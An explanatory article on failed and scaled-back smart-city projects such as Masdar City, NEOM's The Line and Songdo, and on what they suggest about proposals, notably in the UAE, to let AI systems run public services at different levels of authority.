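# Failed smart cities as evidence about AI-driven societal optimization

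## Smart cities and proposals to let AI run public services

A smart city is a city or district that uses sensor data, gathered on a shared software platform, to help run services such as traffic signals, street lighting, water, refuse collection and policing. Since about 2000, governments and technology companies have announced hundreds of such projects. Some work, but backers cancelled others, built them at a fraction of the planned size, or finished them without delivering the promised benefits. Several governments have also taken up the larger idea of having artificial intelligence (AI) systems carry out much of public administration. Skeptics of that idea can cite the failed smart cities, though it is less clear how much the comparison proves, since a smart city can fail for many reasons and only some of them involve software.

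### The control loop

Most smart-city systems work as what engineers call a control loop. Sensors measure a condition, such as the water level in a storm drain. Software called a platform combines that measurement with readings from other devices and stores them in a common format. A program or staff member then compares the result with the city's target and decides what to do. That decision leads to a physical action, such as starting a pump, changing a signal, or sending a patrol car to another street. The sensors measure the new condition, and the loop begins again.

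An adaptive traffic light goes through the whole loop in about a minute and a half. Older lights run on fixed timings that an engineer worked out from a traffic count, perhaps years earlier, while an adaptive light recalculates its timings as traffic changes. At a junction between a main road and a side street, a coil of wire under each lane carries a small current. Each passing car disturbs the current, which lets the controller count it. If a full cycle of the lights lasts 90 seconds and the changeovers take 10, the controller has 80 seconds of green to divide between the two roads. Once a queue is moving, a car crosses the stop line about every two seconds. If 24 cars arrive per cycle on the main road and 8 on the side street in the early afternoon, the controller gives them 60 and 20 seconds of green. That is enough for 30 cars and 10, so each road uses 80% of its capacity.

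At three o'clock a school on the side street lets out, and arrivals there rise to 12 cars per cycle. Twenty seconds of green still clears only ten, so the queue grows by two cars every cycle. The coils register the extra cars, and the software, without an official's approval, changes the green times to about 53 seconds for the main road and 27 for the side street. Both roads again use the same fraction of their capacity, now 90%, and the queue shrinks. Real controllers usually change the timing by only a few seconds at once, and they coordinate with their neighbors so that a group of cars released by one light reaches the next on green. Traffic engineers in Britain and Australia built systems of this kind in the 1970s, long before the term "smart city" was in use.

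A person had to choose the rule of equal shares, which counts a full bus as one vehicle. Someone also decided what the controller may change. It can shift green-light time from one road to another, but it cannot close the side street or stagger the school's hours.

### From the ubiquitous city to the autonomous city

South Korea had the first large national smart city program, called "ubiquitous city" or U-City. The name came from "ubiquitous computing", a term the American computer scientist Mark Weiser coined in the late 1980s for computers built into everyday objects. Korean planners applied the idea to whole districts, and in 2008 parliament passed a law on how to build them.

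Technology vendors then led much of the push for smart cities. IBM launched its Smarter Planet campaign in late 2008 and soon had a line of products for city governments. Cisco, the network equipment maker, had a competing line. In Rio de Janeiro, IBM built an operations center, opened in 2010, that brought feeds from some thirty agencies into a single control room. Vendors offered much the same thing everywhere, a platform that would connect a city's departments and let the city see everything at once. This phase slowed around 2020. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, gave up its plan for the Toronto waterfront in May of that year, and a few months later Cisco decided to stop selling its main city software.

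By then the vocabulary had begun to shift to AI. The Chinese company Alibaba started its City Brain project in Hangzhou in 2016, with traffic lights among its first tasks. *Autonomous urban systems in Songdo, Republic of Korea*, a 2026 case study by the engineering consultant Houssam Al Masri for the United Nations initiative United for Smart Sustainable Cities, describes the same shift in one place. Planners conceived Songdo, a business district on reclaimed land near Incheon, as a U-City. They began adding AI to its traffic, energy and waste systems around 2015, and they have scheduled "AI-driven governance systems" for 2028 to 2030 to allocate resources and deliver public services. Al Masri calls the result an autonomous city, meaning an urban area that integrates AI and networked devices "to allow the city to run with minimal human intervention".

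That definition adds to the older one by taking most staff out of decisions that a smart city may leave entirely to them. Much of the equipment, though, is what earlier brochures called smart, such as traffic signals that retime themselves, heating that adjusts to occupancy, and pneumatic tubes for rubbish. Al Masri's account is promotional and mostly lists functions, so it is better evidence of how the language changed than of how well the systems work.

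Some smart city projects are new settlements planned as a whole on empty land, like Songdo or NEOM in the Saudi desert. Others, like those in Rio and Hangzhou, added technology to cities where millions of people already lived. The difference matters for any inference about AI because a from-scratch city is a property venture as well as a technical one, and it can fail because nobody moves in, even if all its sensors work. An existing city still has its residents if its control room works poorly.

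### Societal optimization and the authority to act

What governments now have in view is broader than a better control room. Societal optimization means using a system to choose or adjust public services so as to raise a stated measure of outcomes for a whole population. It needs an objective, which is the quantity that the system's operators set it to raise or lower. It needs data about the population and the services. And it needs some authority to act on what it works out. In symbols, the system searches a set *A* of permitted actions for the action *a* that makes the expected value of a measure *M* as large as possible, given the data *D*:

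choose *a* in *A* to maximize E[*M* | *a*, *D*]

For the traffic light, *D* is the count from the coils, *A* is the set of ways to divide 80 seconds, and *M* is some score for smooth traffic, such as the equal use of capacity. For a health service, *D* might be millions of patient records, *A* the opening hours of clinics and the order of waiting lists, and *M* the population's expected years of healthy life. The formula is the same, but it is far harder to fill in for the health service. Few people disagree about what a junction is for, but people do disagree about whether a health service should add the most years in total or look after the worst-off first. Someone has to settle that question before the formula can be used.

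Authority comes in degrees, and plans that sound alike often differ in how much of it they grant. It helps to separate five levels.

| Level of authority | What the system may do | Municipal example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Report | Show conditions to staff | A control-room map of late buses |
| 2. Recommend | Propose an action that a person must approve | Software ranks restaurants by risk, and the chief inspector picks which to visit |
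| 3. Act unless a person objects | Carry out an action after a period in which staff can cancel it | Tonight's pumping schedule starts at ten unless the duty engineer rejects it |
| 4. Act alone within limits | Carry out actions inside bounds that people fixed beforehand | The adaptive traffic light |
| 5. Set the objectives | Choose which quantity to raise | A system decides that signals should serve bus punctuality instead of car delay, or that road money should go to clinics |

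When an official doesn't respond, a level-two system is held up but a level-three system goes ahead. This difference shrinks if the official at level two approves whatever appears on the screen, so the formal level is an upper bound on how much control people keep. At levels two to four, the system finds the best action for a given *M*, and the levels differ in what happens to its answer. At level five, the system chooses *M* itself. The boundary between levels four and five is not sharp, because operators who tell a level-four system only to "improve service quality" leave it to work out what quality is, and to that extent it sets its own objective.

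The level also doesn't measure the stakes. Traffic lights have operated at level four for half a century without much complaint, because the set *A* is tiny and a bad choice delays a driver by a minute. A level-two system that recommends which families should lose a benefit can do far more damage. Judging a proposal therefore requires knowing both the system's level and its limits.

Mushkani (2025), in *Urban AI Governance Must Embed Legal Reasonableness for Democratic and Sustainable Cities*, uses a similar scale with four tiers. A "tool" supplies measurements, an "assistant" offers options, an "associate" handles routine tasks while people step in on exceptions, and a "pioneer" explores new policies whose results people review. The associate tier combines levels three and four, so it doesn't show whether anyone can object before the system acts. Mushkani also contrasts today's smart city,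 where software analyzes separate services and officials decide, with one run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to coordinate across every domain. This single system would propose measures, carry them out and improve itself across all services at once, under constitutional limits and a citizens' veto. The contrast in scope is fair, but Mushkani overstates the difference in who decides, since adaptive traffic signals have long acted without waiting for an official.

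### What governments now propose

The most explicit plans come from the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Abu Dhabi, its largest emirate, announced its strategy on January 21, 2025, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Abu Dhabi Aims to be World’s First Fully AI-Native Government* (2025). The emirate aims to be "AI-native" by 2027, with AI built into all government systems. The Department of Government Enablement's *Abu Dhabi to be the world’s first fully AI-native government* sets targets of digitizing and automating 100% of processes and introducing more than 200 AI tools, on a budget of 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion). The department expects the strategy to add more than 24 billion dirhams to the emirate's economic output by 2027.

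A target of automating every process doesn't specify how much authority the software has, because software can prepare an entire permit and still need a signature. In a later update, the Department of Government Enablement wrote of training staff to use AI in ways that "enhance, rather than replace, human-centred public service". Individual systems show the level of authority more clearly. Abu Dhabi has a pilot with OpenAI that translates government rules into a form AI systems can read and then checks applications against them, beginning with food imports. As Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, officials can trace each assessment back to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision, which puts the pilot at level two.

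AutoGov goes further. *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (Rashid, 2026) describes it as a feature that the emirate launched in October 2025 in TAMM, its app for more than 1,000 government services. AutoGov renews licenses, pays bills and books routine health appointments. Residents enter their preferences and consent once. After that, the official Ruba Al Hassan said of car registration, "It just happens." This is level four within narrow limits, because use is optional and the tasks are limited to those where little has changed since last time. In medicine, the emirate gives software less authority. The software flags patients at risk of diabetes, heart failure or kidney disease, and the doctor decides on treatment.

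The federal government has used bolder language. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, announced that half of federal sectors and services would move to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making" within two years. In his statement, in the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, he said AI would carry out series of actions "without human intervention", and would evaluate results and make improvements in real time. He also said the government would assess ministers and directors general on how well and how fast they adopt the change.

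How much authority the plan would grant depends on what "agentic" means. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes a system that plans its own steps and uses other software to reach a goal, while a person sets the goal and the boundaries. By that description, the UAE plan amounts to level four across half of a national government. It stops short of level five, but a system that evaluates its own results needs a standard, and the April statement does not settle who writes it. The working group belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, and its members come from governments facing the same choice. It thinks that agentic AI could bring real value, but that capabilities are developing faster than safeguards.

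The steps since April have been more cautious than the announcement. In May the cabinet told every federal entity to form a team, headed by its minister or chief, to carry out the conversion and set the targets and indicators for judging it, according to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. So people still choose the measures, at least for the program as a whole. The government launched its first four agents the same month, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. In the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, the procurement agent "supports procurement teams" and the customer-service agent gives staff quicker access to information, which sounds like levels one and two. By August a senior official, Huda Al Hashimi, was describing the principle as "Human leads,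 AI enables", according to the Indian news agency ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

The two-year target still stands. On November 25, 2026, the cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform called FedAI, and two days later the government named 17 companies and institutions as its first partners. In *UAE's next AI leap*, Gokulan lists the goals as training 80,000 federal employees, cutting the time government operations take by at least half, and improving the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%. The last goal is hard to interpret because an office that already gets 90% of cases right cannot become 90% more accurate in the ordinary sense, though it could make 90% fewer errors.

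American cities are asking for much less. Dedyaev (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*, compared thirty uses of AI by federal, state and municipal authorities, and sorted them by whether they mainly control people, such as by detecting violations or restricting access to services, or mainly support them. Federal uses leaned toward control. States mixed the two, particularly in welfare and public health, and cities mostly used AI to streamline everyday operations and their dealings with residents. Dedyaev chose the cases for comparison, so they do not show how common each use is. A network of ten American cities fits the municipal pattern. Its organizers write in Data-Smart City Solutions' *You Can't Build AI-Ready Cities Without Civic Infrastructure* that they want to learn where AI can summarize residents' concerns and spot patterns in services, with human judgment "at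 the center". These uses are at level one, or at most level two.

Traffic control is the familiar municipal example in China. Mushkani cites a 2019 study for the claim that AI-based signal control in Shanghai cut peak congestion by about 15%, and treats this as a benefit of "intermediate" autonomy. If the system retimes the signals itself, it belongs at level four, with limits much like those of the single junction but spread over a large network. Mushkani mentions the figure only in passing and does not say how congestion was measured, so it suggests that such systems can help but is not a dependable estimate of how much.

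Most of the systems now running, then, either advise people or act alone on small, repetitive tasks. The UAE's federal plan would extend level four from timing green lights to a large share of what a government does, and the smart-city record seems to count against plans that broad. The argument is that smart cities failed because their builders supplied things residents did not need, collected data without residents' consent, tied the city to one supplier, or managed by metrics that no longer reflected what people cared about. A government that hands its services to AI would still have to find out what people need, win their consent, buy the system from someone and give it something to measure. The causes of failure would therefore carry over, and AI management should be expected to fail too, however good the software. This argument holds only if those were the real causes, rather than,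 say, a weak property market or the high failure rate of large projects of any sort, and if a far more capable system would not remove them.

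## What counts as a failed smart city

Using failed smart cities as evidence about AI-run government requires a list of failures, and people disagree about what belongs on it. Critics have called all of these failures: a Toronto district that was never built, a pair of Saudi skyscrapers on which work has stopped, and Songdo, where some 200,000 people now live. These projects went wrong in different ways, and Songdo may not have failed at all. Looking for common causes makes little sense until the outcomes have been sorted.

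### Four outcomes

Some backers cancel a project before they build it, as Sidewalk Labs did in Toronto. Others start building, then halt the work or shrink the plan. Some finish the system but find that few people use it, which is roughly what happened to a travel-planning app in Columbus, Ohio. In other projects, people live in the district and use its equipment, but they never get the benefit that justified the expense, such as lower energy use or quicker ambulances.

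The evidence gets harder to collect further down this list. A press release can establish a cancellation. Showing that a project shrank requires the original plan and a recent map or census. Showing low use requires records that operators often keep private, such as the number of log-ins or the tonnes of rubbish that went through the tubes.

Measuring the fourth outcome requires a comparison with something nobody observed. If residents use *E*₁ units of energy with the system and would have used *E*₀ without it, the saving is *E*₀ − *E*₁, but a meter can measure only *E*₁. In an existing city, an analyst can estimate *E*₀ from the same buildings' energy use before the installation. A city built from scratch has no earlier data, so the analyst has to find other buildings of similar age and size, with households of similar income, and the estimate depends heavily on which buildings are chosen.

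A large project can have several of these outcomes at once, since its parts fare differently. Its outcome can also change over time, so a verdict needs to include the date it applies to.

### Whose promise

Failure also depends on what a smart city's backers promised, and they promise different things to different people. The government that provides the land may want foreign investment. The developer wants to sell apartments, and the technology vendor wants a project to show its other customers. Residents, who usually had no part in the contract, want a decent school and a short commute. The same district can therefore satisfy the developer and disappoint everyone else.

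Backers also revise their promises. The planners of NEOM, a development region in northwestern Saudi Arabia, have cut their target for 2030 from 1.5 million residents to at most 100,000. If 100,000 people live there in 2030, the project will have met its revised target with one fifteenth of the residents first planned. It is fairer to judge a project against what its backers promised when they sought land, money or permission, and to count later revisions as part of the result. This standard is strict because it counts a reduction against the project even when a government was sensible to cut a bad plan early.

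### Masdar City

Masdar City, on the edge of Abu Dhabi, was scaled back early. The state-owned energy company Masdar announced it in 2006, and the British architects Foster + Partners designed a compact district of about six square kilometers for some 50,000 residents and tens of thousands of commuters. The company promised that the city would have no net carbon emissions, no waste and no cars. People would travel beneath the streets in small driverless electric pods that would take each passenger straight to their chosen stop. The city was due to be finished around 2016.

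The pods began running in late 2010 between a car park and the Masdar Institute, a graduate university and the first part of the district to open. By then the company had reviewed the plan, moved completion to the 2020s, given up on generating all the power on site, and decided not to extend the pods beyond the pilot line. The builders would have had to raise the whole city on a platform to make room for them, which was very expensive, and ordinary electric vehicles had improved in the meantime. In early 2016, about when the district should have been finished, some 300 people lived there, all students at the institute.

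The geographer Federico Cugurullo, who did fieldwork at the site, attributes this to the developer treating the city mainly as a place to test and market clean technology with industrial partners. In his account, the developer chose components for their commercial promise, with less thought for how they would fit together as a town, and set aside environmental and social aims when they were not profitable. The history of the pods fits his account, but the 2008 financial crisis and the cost of the platform would explain it about as well.

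The district has grown since 2016, and the developer has added apartment blocks. Many population figures online are old or count workers as well as residents, so they cannot be compared with a target of 50,000 residents.

### NEOM and The Line

The centerpiece of NEOM was The Line, planned as two parallel skyscrapers as tall as the Empire State Building and 170 kilometers long. NEOM's publicity described a "cognitive" city, where AI would use residents' data to anticipate their needs. Projected costs once exceeded $1 trillion (Martin, 2026, *Saudi's NEOM halts work on The Line until after 2030*).

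NEOM's executives lowered the population target to 300,000 in 2024. Aiman al-Mudaifer, who became chief executive in 2025, then cut it to one-fifteenth of the original after a strategic review. Martin's figures cover all of NEOM, so they overstate the population now expected for The Line. The Line's planned length shrank even more, to 2.4 kilometers by 2025, about 1.4% of the original, according to DW's *Saudi Arabia reshapes Vision 2030 around new priorities* (2026).

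In May 2026 Martin reported that NEOM had postponed further work on The Line until after 2030 at the earliest, while designers rework the towers to cut costs. Nobody could tell him when the redesign would be ready or when new money might follow. The report relies on unnamed sources, and NEOM did not immediately comment, but later news agrees with it. In October, Hochwarth (2026), in *The Line wird immer kleiner*, described the project as stalled for reasons of cost, technology and politics. A Reuters story carried by Gulf Times that month, *Saudi Arabia quietly shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venue* (2026), cited sources who expected the government to scrap the $2.5 billion stadium. Trojena, NEOM's mountain resort, has lost the 2029 Asian Winter Games to Almaty in Kazakhstan and will also get no new investment until after 2030.

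The surviving parts of NEOM are mostly industrial. NEOM plans to spend about $3 billion on Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea. Oxagon's port became more valuable to Saudi Arabia after the Strait of Hormuz closed. The government is also paying for utilities and data connections there to attract AI data centers, so NEOM may supply computing power to AI systems elsewhere long before it has a city for AI to run.

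Most of the explanations concern money. Martin lists widening budget deficits, disappointing foreign investment and doubts about feasibility, all of which predate the war with Iran that then hurt the economy further. Alice Gower, a consultant, also cited low oil prices and told DW that many of the kingdom's giant projects "could be described as unrealistic from the outset". Nobody has lived in The Line, so its software has never been tested on residents.

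### How many people live in Songdo

Songdo is harder to judge because its developers built most of it and people moved in. *Smart City Songdo?* (Peyrard and Gelézeau, 2020) puts the population at about 70,000 in 2016 and 152,310 in 2019. *Songdo City* (Jung, 2024), a study for an institute that promotes new cities, describes it as "approaching 200,000". The latest count, 210,000 for the administrative district of Songdo-dong, is from an October 2024 asiae.co.kr article, *'Population Influx' Increases Administrative Demand in Songdo International City*. Songdo no longer fits the description "ghost city", which journalists often used in the late 2010s.

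Whether 210,000 is a success depends on the target, and the published targets differ almost eightfold, partly because "Songdo" can mean two areas. The lowest target is in *Customer Value Research and ServQual Surveys as Methods for Information Need Analysis* (Ilhan, Möhlmann and Stock, 2015), a resident survey that cites a plan for 65,000 residents and 300,000 workers. The area it describes, 1,425 acres or just under six square kilometers, is about the size of the international business district at the center. *The Ubiquitous-Eco-City of Songdo* (Mullins, 2017) cites the development authority's 2011 projection of 253,000 residents and 300,000 daytime commuters.

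| Target for residents | Cited by | Share reached in 2019 (152,310) | Share reached by 2024 (210,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65,000, business district | Ilhan and colleagues | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| 250,000 by 2020 | Peyrard and Gelézeau | 61% | 84% |
| 253,000 | Mullins | 60% | 83% |
| 300,000 | Al Masri | 51% | 70% |
| 500,000 by 2020 | Jung | 30% | 42% |

The two highest targets look doubtful. Al Masri concedes that Songdo has struggled to reach 300,000 residents, but others give that number for workers or commuters, so he may have confused the two. Jung's 500,000 is about twice the authority's own projection, and may include commuters or the other two districts of the Incheon Free Economic Zone, the low-tax area that includes Songdo. The targets of 250,000 and 253,000 come from the authority and nearly match. Measured against them, Songdo was about three-fifths full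 at the deadline and more than four-fifths full a few years later.

Mullins explains that the authority and its American developer, Gale International, designed Songdo for foreign companies and their staff. When foreign investment fell short after the 2008 financial crisis, they turned to middle-class Koreans but kept the same projected number of residents. In 2019, only 3,457 of Songdo's 152,310 residents (2.3%) were foreigners. The Korean newcomers wanted Korean restaurants, open-air food markets and private cram schools, which the plan had barely allowed for. Many also needed to travel to Seoul, which took an hour and a half or more by metro, so they drove, and the authority narrowed bicycle lanes to widen the roads.

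The record on foreign investment is also mixed. Jung reports that the free economic zone had attracted $16 billion by 2023, far above an initial goal of $6 billion. But the $6 billion was what Gale had promised to bring to Songdo, and the zone also covers two other districts, so the comparison overstates Songdo's success. The project failed badly as a contract between the government, Gale, and Gale's Korean partner, the steel group POSCO. Gale did not deliver the agreed amount, the government fined the company and bought back some of its land, and Gale's stake ended in lawsuits with POSCO.

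Songdo has done well, however, as an ordinary new town, which was its original purpose. Peyrard and Gelézeau trace it to a 1988 government plan for two million new homes. They also followed press coverage from 1987 to 2017 and found that the favored description kept changing, from "new" to "green" to "ubiquitous" to "smart", with some labels lasting only two or three years. Son, a director at the authority, uses the latest label, "AI City", in the slides *“IFEZ” (Incheon Free Economic Zone) City Model*, and ends them by declaring that the city of the future "already exists". It is difficult to hold the builders to any one of these promises because they have so often been replaced by new ones.

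### Whether Songdo is smart

The residents whom Peyrard and Gelézeau interviewed saw little of this city of the future. The two geographers, who worked in Songdo at different times between 2014 and 2020, concluded that it is "hardly smarter than any contemporary city". One resident had never heard of the ubiquitous city. Another thought the online medical service was too expensive and had lost the machine for it. A third enjoyed calling the elevator from inside the apartment at first, then decided it was useless. A fourth, who lived in one of the luxury towers, had never tried the home control system. They used their phones for maps, buses and much else, as people do all over South Korea. Songdo's sensors did let them see exactly where their bus was, a real advantage over neighboring towns in 2020, although people in Seoul could do the same.

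Each researcher interviewed only about a dozen residents about daily life, and Gelézeau found respondents through long-standing contacts, so we can't estimate from these interviews what share of residents use the systems. Still, the answers barely changed over six years or between the two interviewers. They suggest that the home systems, at least, fit the third outcome, in which the equipment works but people ignore it. Some of the indifference arises because the older apartment blocks, one of them built in 2006, don't have the newer equipment.

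The best-known system in Songdo is a network of underground tubes that sucks rubbish from buildings to a central plant. In 2019 parts of it were malfunctioning, and more than 800 homes near Central Park lacked proper collection. All the satisfied users Peyrard met lived in the most luxurious apartments. Public bins on the street open only with a resident's key, and an official told Mullins that most people forget theirs, so rubbish piles up beside the bins.

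The 2013 survey by Ilhan and colleagues came out more favorably. They interviewed 21 residents at home, 14 of them students. On a scale from one to seven, each person rated how far a ubiquitous city should have a given service and how far Songdo did have it. The score for the service is the gap between the two averages:

gap = experience − expectation

A positive gap means that Songdo did better than residents expected. The waste system scored 6.3 for experience and 6.1 for expectation, a gap of +0.2. Controlling the apartment by phone did worst among the services in the published results, with a gap of −1.6, perhaps because the phone system was very slow. The researchers concluded that the services more or less met residents' needs for information.

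They also warned that 21 people are too few to generalize from, and the data have other weaknesses. Because the students lived in dormitories that lacked some of the services, they could not answer every question, and the number of answers varied by service. The paper reports only some of its 21 questions. A gap score also measures disappointment, not usefulness. A service that people rate two out of seven on both counts gets a gap of zero, the same as one they rate seven on both.

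In the second half of the survey, Ilhan and colleagues asked Gale and Cisco, which supplied the city's network, to guess how residents would rate each service. Gale's guess for lighting control was almost exactly right, while Cisco's was 1.8 points too high on the seven-point scale. The sample was so small that this is only weak evidence, but it suggests that a supplier can misjudge its customers even when they are fairly content.

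Whether Songdo looks like a failure also depends on when someone visits. When Gelézeau visited in 2014 and 2016, residents told her that it felt like the countryside, partly because it had no cinema. One shopping mall had stood idle for six years after its builder went bankrupt, but it opened soon afterward with a cinema, and by 2020 families were spending their weekends there. More than half of the planned construction was still unfinished at that point, whereas Jung describes Songdo in 2024 as around 90% developed. A critic who visited in 2014 and a promoter who visited in 2024 could both have honestly reported what they saw.

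### The gains claimed for Songdo

If Al Masri's figures are right, none of this matters much, because Songdo performs very well whether or not its residents notice. His case study, which the UN's telecommunications agency published, lists 25 indicators. It reports that carbon emissions per resident are 40% below those of "conventional cities", congestion is down by 10–20% and water leakage by 40–50%. It also reports that residents recycle more than 70% of their waste, emergency services respond 30–40% faster, crime has fallen by 10–15%, and over 85% of residents report high satisfaction.

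The heading above the list weakens it as evidence, because Al Masri describes the indicators there as results "achieved or intended" and does not mark which are which. He gives no method, year or source for any figure. His comparisons are with "other cities of similar size", "the global average" or "nearby cities", and he names none of the cities. In the terms used above, he reports *E*₀ − *E*₁ without saying how *E*₀ was estimated, or even whether *E*₁ was measured.

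Some of the figures also conflict with Al Masri's own timeline. He credits the faster emergency response partly to autonomous drones, which he schedules for 2025 to 2027. He dates the waste tubes to between 2020 and 2023, though residents were already rating them in 2013. In the study, energy use *per person* is 30–40% lower than in similar cities, but the agency's short summary of his work gives the figure as 30–40% lower energy use in *buildings*.

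Claims about Songdo's green building certificates can be checked against public records. Al Masri reports that over 80% of the city's buildings hold a certificate from LEED, an American rating scheme for green construction, or follow "equivalent" standards. Peyrard and Gelézeau searched the public LEED records in 2020 and found 118 buildings that were meant to qualify. Half had not yet been built. Of the rest, only one, an international school, was fully certified, and the others were waiting for performance data. More may have qualified since, and "equivalent" is a loose term, but a certificate for a building's design is not evidence that the building saves energy.

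In a master's thesis, *A study on the sustainable infrastructure of the Songdo City Project*, Baek (2015) added up the materials and energy flowing into and out of the city and found that consumption was generally above the South Korean average. Jung cites the same thesis for the finding that the average resident used more electricity and water than other South Koreans. This contradicts the picture of Songdo as an unusually frugal city, at least for the years before it began adding AI.

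Songdo's high consumption does not show that the technology saved nothing. Baek attributes it to the habits of well-off households. Suppose an average Korean household uses 100 units of electricity and a wealthy one with a large apartment uses 140. If smart controls cut the wealthy household's use by 15%, it still uses 119 units, more than the average. A fair test would compare Songdo's households with equally wealthy ones in new buildings elsewhere. Neither Baek's averages nor Al Masri's unnamed cities provide that comparison, so it remains unknown whether Songdo's systems save energy.

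The table below classifies these projects by the four outcomes. Songdo has four rows because its backers' promises did not all have the same outcome.

| Project | Promise | Result | Type of outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sidewalk Labs, Toronto | A new waterfront district full of sensors | The company withdrew in May 2020 | Cancelled before building |
| Masdar City | About 50,000 residents, no net carbon emissions and driverless pods by around 2016 | Some 300 residents in early 2016 and one pilot pod line; the district has grown since | Shrunk |
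| NEOM and The Line | A 170-kilometer city; 1.5 million residents across NEOM by 2030 | Work on The Line reportedly halted until after 2030; NEOM's target cut to 100,000 at most | Shrunk and halted |
| Songdo as a place to live | About 250,000 residents by 2020 | 152,310 in 2019 and about 210,000 by 2024 | Late, but none of the four |
| Songdo as an international hub | Foreign companies and their staff | 2.3% of residents were foreign in 2019; investment figures cover a wider area | Lived in without much of the promised benefit |
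| Songdo's smart homes | Remote control and online health checks | The residents interviewed made little use of them | Built but little used |
| Songdo's energy savings | Much lower energy use and emissions | No sound comparison with similar households | Unknown |

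## What the failures can and cannot show

Masdar City shrank and The Line stalled, but large projects without smart technology also shrink and stall. Judging whether smart technology was a cause depends partly on how often projects fail without it. If they fail often, another failed smart city is roughly what one should expect, and it gives little reason for extra doubt about AI.

### How often large projects go wrong

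Bent Flyvbjerg, a project management researcher, reports in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) that nine out of ten megaprojects, which typically cost a billion dollars or more, run over budget. Overruns of up to 50% after adjusting for inflation are common, and some are far larger. Boston's highway tunnel, the Big Dig, cost 220% more than planned, and the Sydney Opera House cost 1,400% more. Overruns have stayed about this high for the 70 years with comparable data, on every continent studied.

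A building can run over budget and still succeed, as the Opera House did. The problem in smart cities was closer to a shortfall in benefits, which Flyvbjerg also finds common. His *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that, on average, one group of transport projects cost 40.3% more than forecast and attracted 47.8% less traffic. A project with those results would cost about 2.7 times the forecast per trip (1.403 / 0.522).

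IT projects have a different pattern. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects that companies and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, and underruns were about as common as overruns. But the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate, because a minority went far over. The worst was a job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

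Beyond twice the estimate, the costs followed a power law, a pattern in which extreme values are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. With the exponent that the researchers estimated, the share of these badly overrun projects that cost more than *x* times their estimate is

(*x*/2)^−1.3

That gives 41% above four times the estimate and 5% above twenty times. The true record is probably worse, because only 29 of the 367 firms approached agreed to share data and the sample leaves out cancelled projects.

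Most IT projects come in near their budget, but a few overrun disastrously. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think this happens because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one part causes faults in others. They give networks of connected sensors as an example, and they showed in a computer simulation that such chain reactions could produce the pattern they found. The simulation can't establish that this happened in the real projects. If it did, the technology may be partly to blame for some smart-city failures, because smart-city platforms connect systems that used to run separately, and those connections could cause failures even if the software made good decisions.

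### New cities with and without sensors

A from-scratch city also has to attract residents, and many never do. *Introducing the New Cities Map* (Yeo Thompson, Lockhart and Siame, 2023) catalogs 353 new-city projects from 1945 to 2021 that aimed for more than 100,000 people. More than three-quarters are in the Global South, according to the Charter Cities Institute's *Introducing the New Cities Map* (2024). A catalog of projects doesn't show how they turned out. The institute also promotes new cities with their own systems of governance.

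The geographer Sarah Moser, who heads the New Cities Lab at McGill University, has followed the recent wave more closely. According to a McGill summary of one of her talks, more than half of the planned cities had not broken ground at the time. Some of those were probably too new to have started, so the figure is not a failure rate. Better figures are hard to get. *Reflections on researching new cities underway in the Global South* (Moser and Côté-Roy, 2022) lists access to people and information among the field's main difficulties.

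New towns can also do well. Britain's post-war new towns are home to about 2.8 million people, according to the Royal Town Planning Institute. Moser told the organization NewCities that today's projects have much faster timetables and more private money, and that developers build many of them only for the rich. Any of these differences could make a new city fail, whether or not it has sensors.

They also make a fair comparison difficult. Branswell (2021) notes in *Tracking the bold promise of new planned cities*, a profile of Moser's lab, that many of the recent projects use the label "smart". Comparing smart new cities with ordinary ones would therefore mostly mean comparing recent, privately financed projects with older, public ones. A higher failure rate among the smart cities could come from the financing.

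### Bad timing and famous cases

Outside shocks hit several of the best-known projects. The 2008 financial crisis came just as Masdar and Songdo were looking for investors and tenants. Sidewalk Labs left Toronto in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, although people still dispute how much the pandemic contributed to that decision. If the financial crisis delayed both Masdar and Songdo, an analyst who treats their failures as two separate pieces of evidence would count the effect of the crisis twice.

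The well-known cases are also not a random sample, because an unfinished desert skyscraper gets more press coverage than a working water meter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 200 smart-city projects fail, and that journalists write about half of the failures and one in twenty of the other projects. Readers then hear of 30 failures and 7 other projects, and conclude that 81% of projects fail when the true figure is 30%. Vendors and city governments create the opposite bias by publicizing the pilots that went well.

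### How much one failure should change anyone's mind

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To update a belief, one multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | claim true) / P(observation | claim false)

The percentages in this example are invented because nobody has reliable ones. Suppose that 75% of ordinary new cities miss their targets, and an observer thinks smart technology is equally likely to leave that rate unchanged or raise it to 80%. The observer then learns that a new smart city has missed its targets. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.75, or about 1.07, so the probability that the technology raises the failure rate goes from 50% to about 52%.

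More cases help little. Ten failures in a row would raise the probability to 66%, but only if nobody had left out any successes. Each success multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.25, or 0.8. If eight cities out of ten miss their targets, the probability is still only 52%, and if eighty out of a hundred do, it is 67%. It would be hard to find a hundred smart cities that were built from scratch and are old enough to judge.

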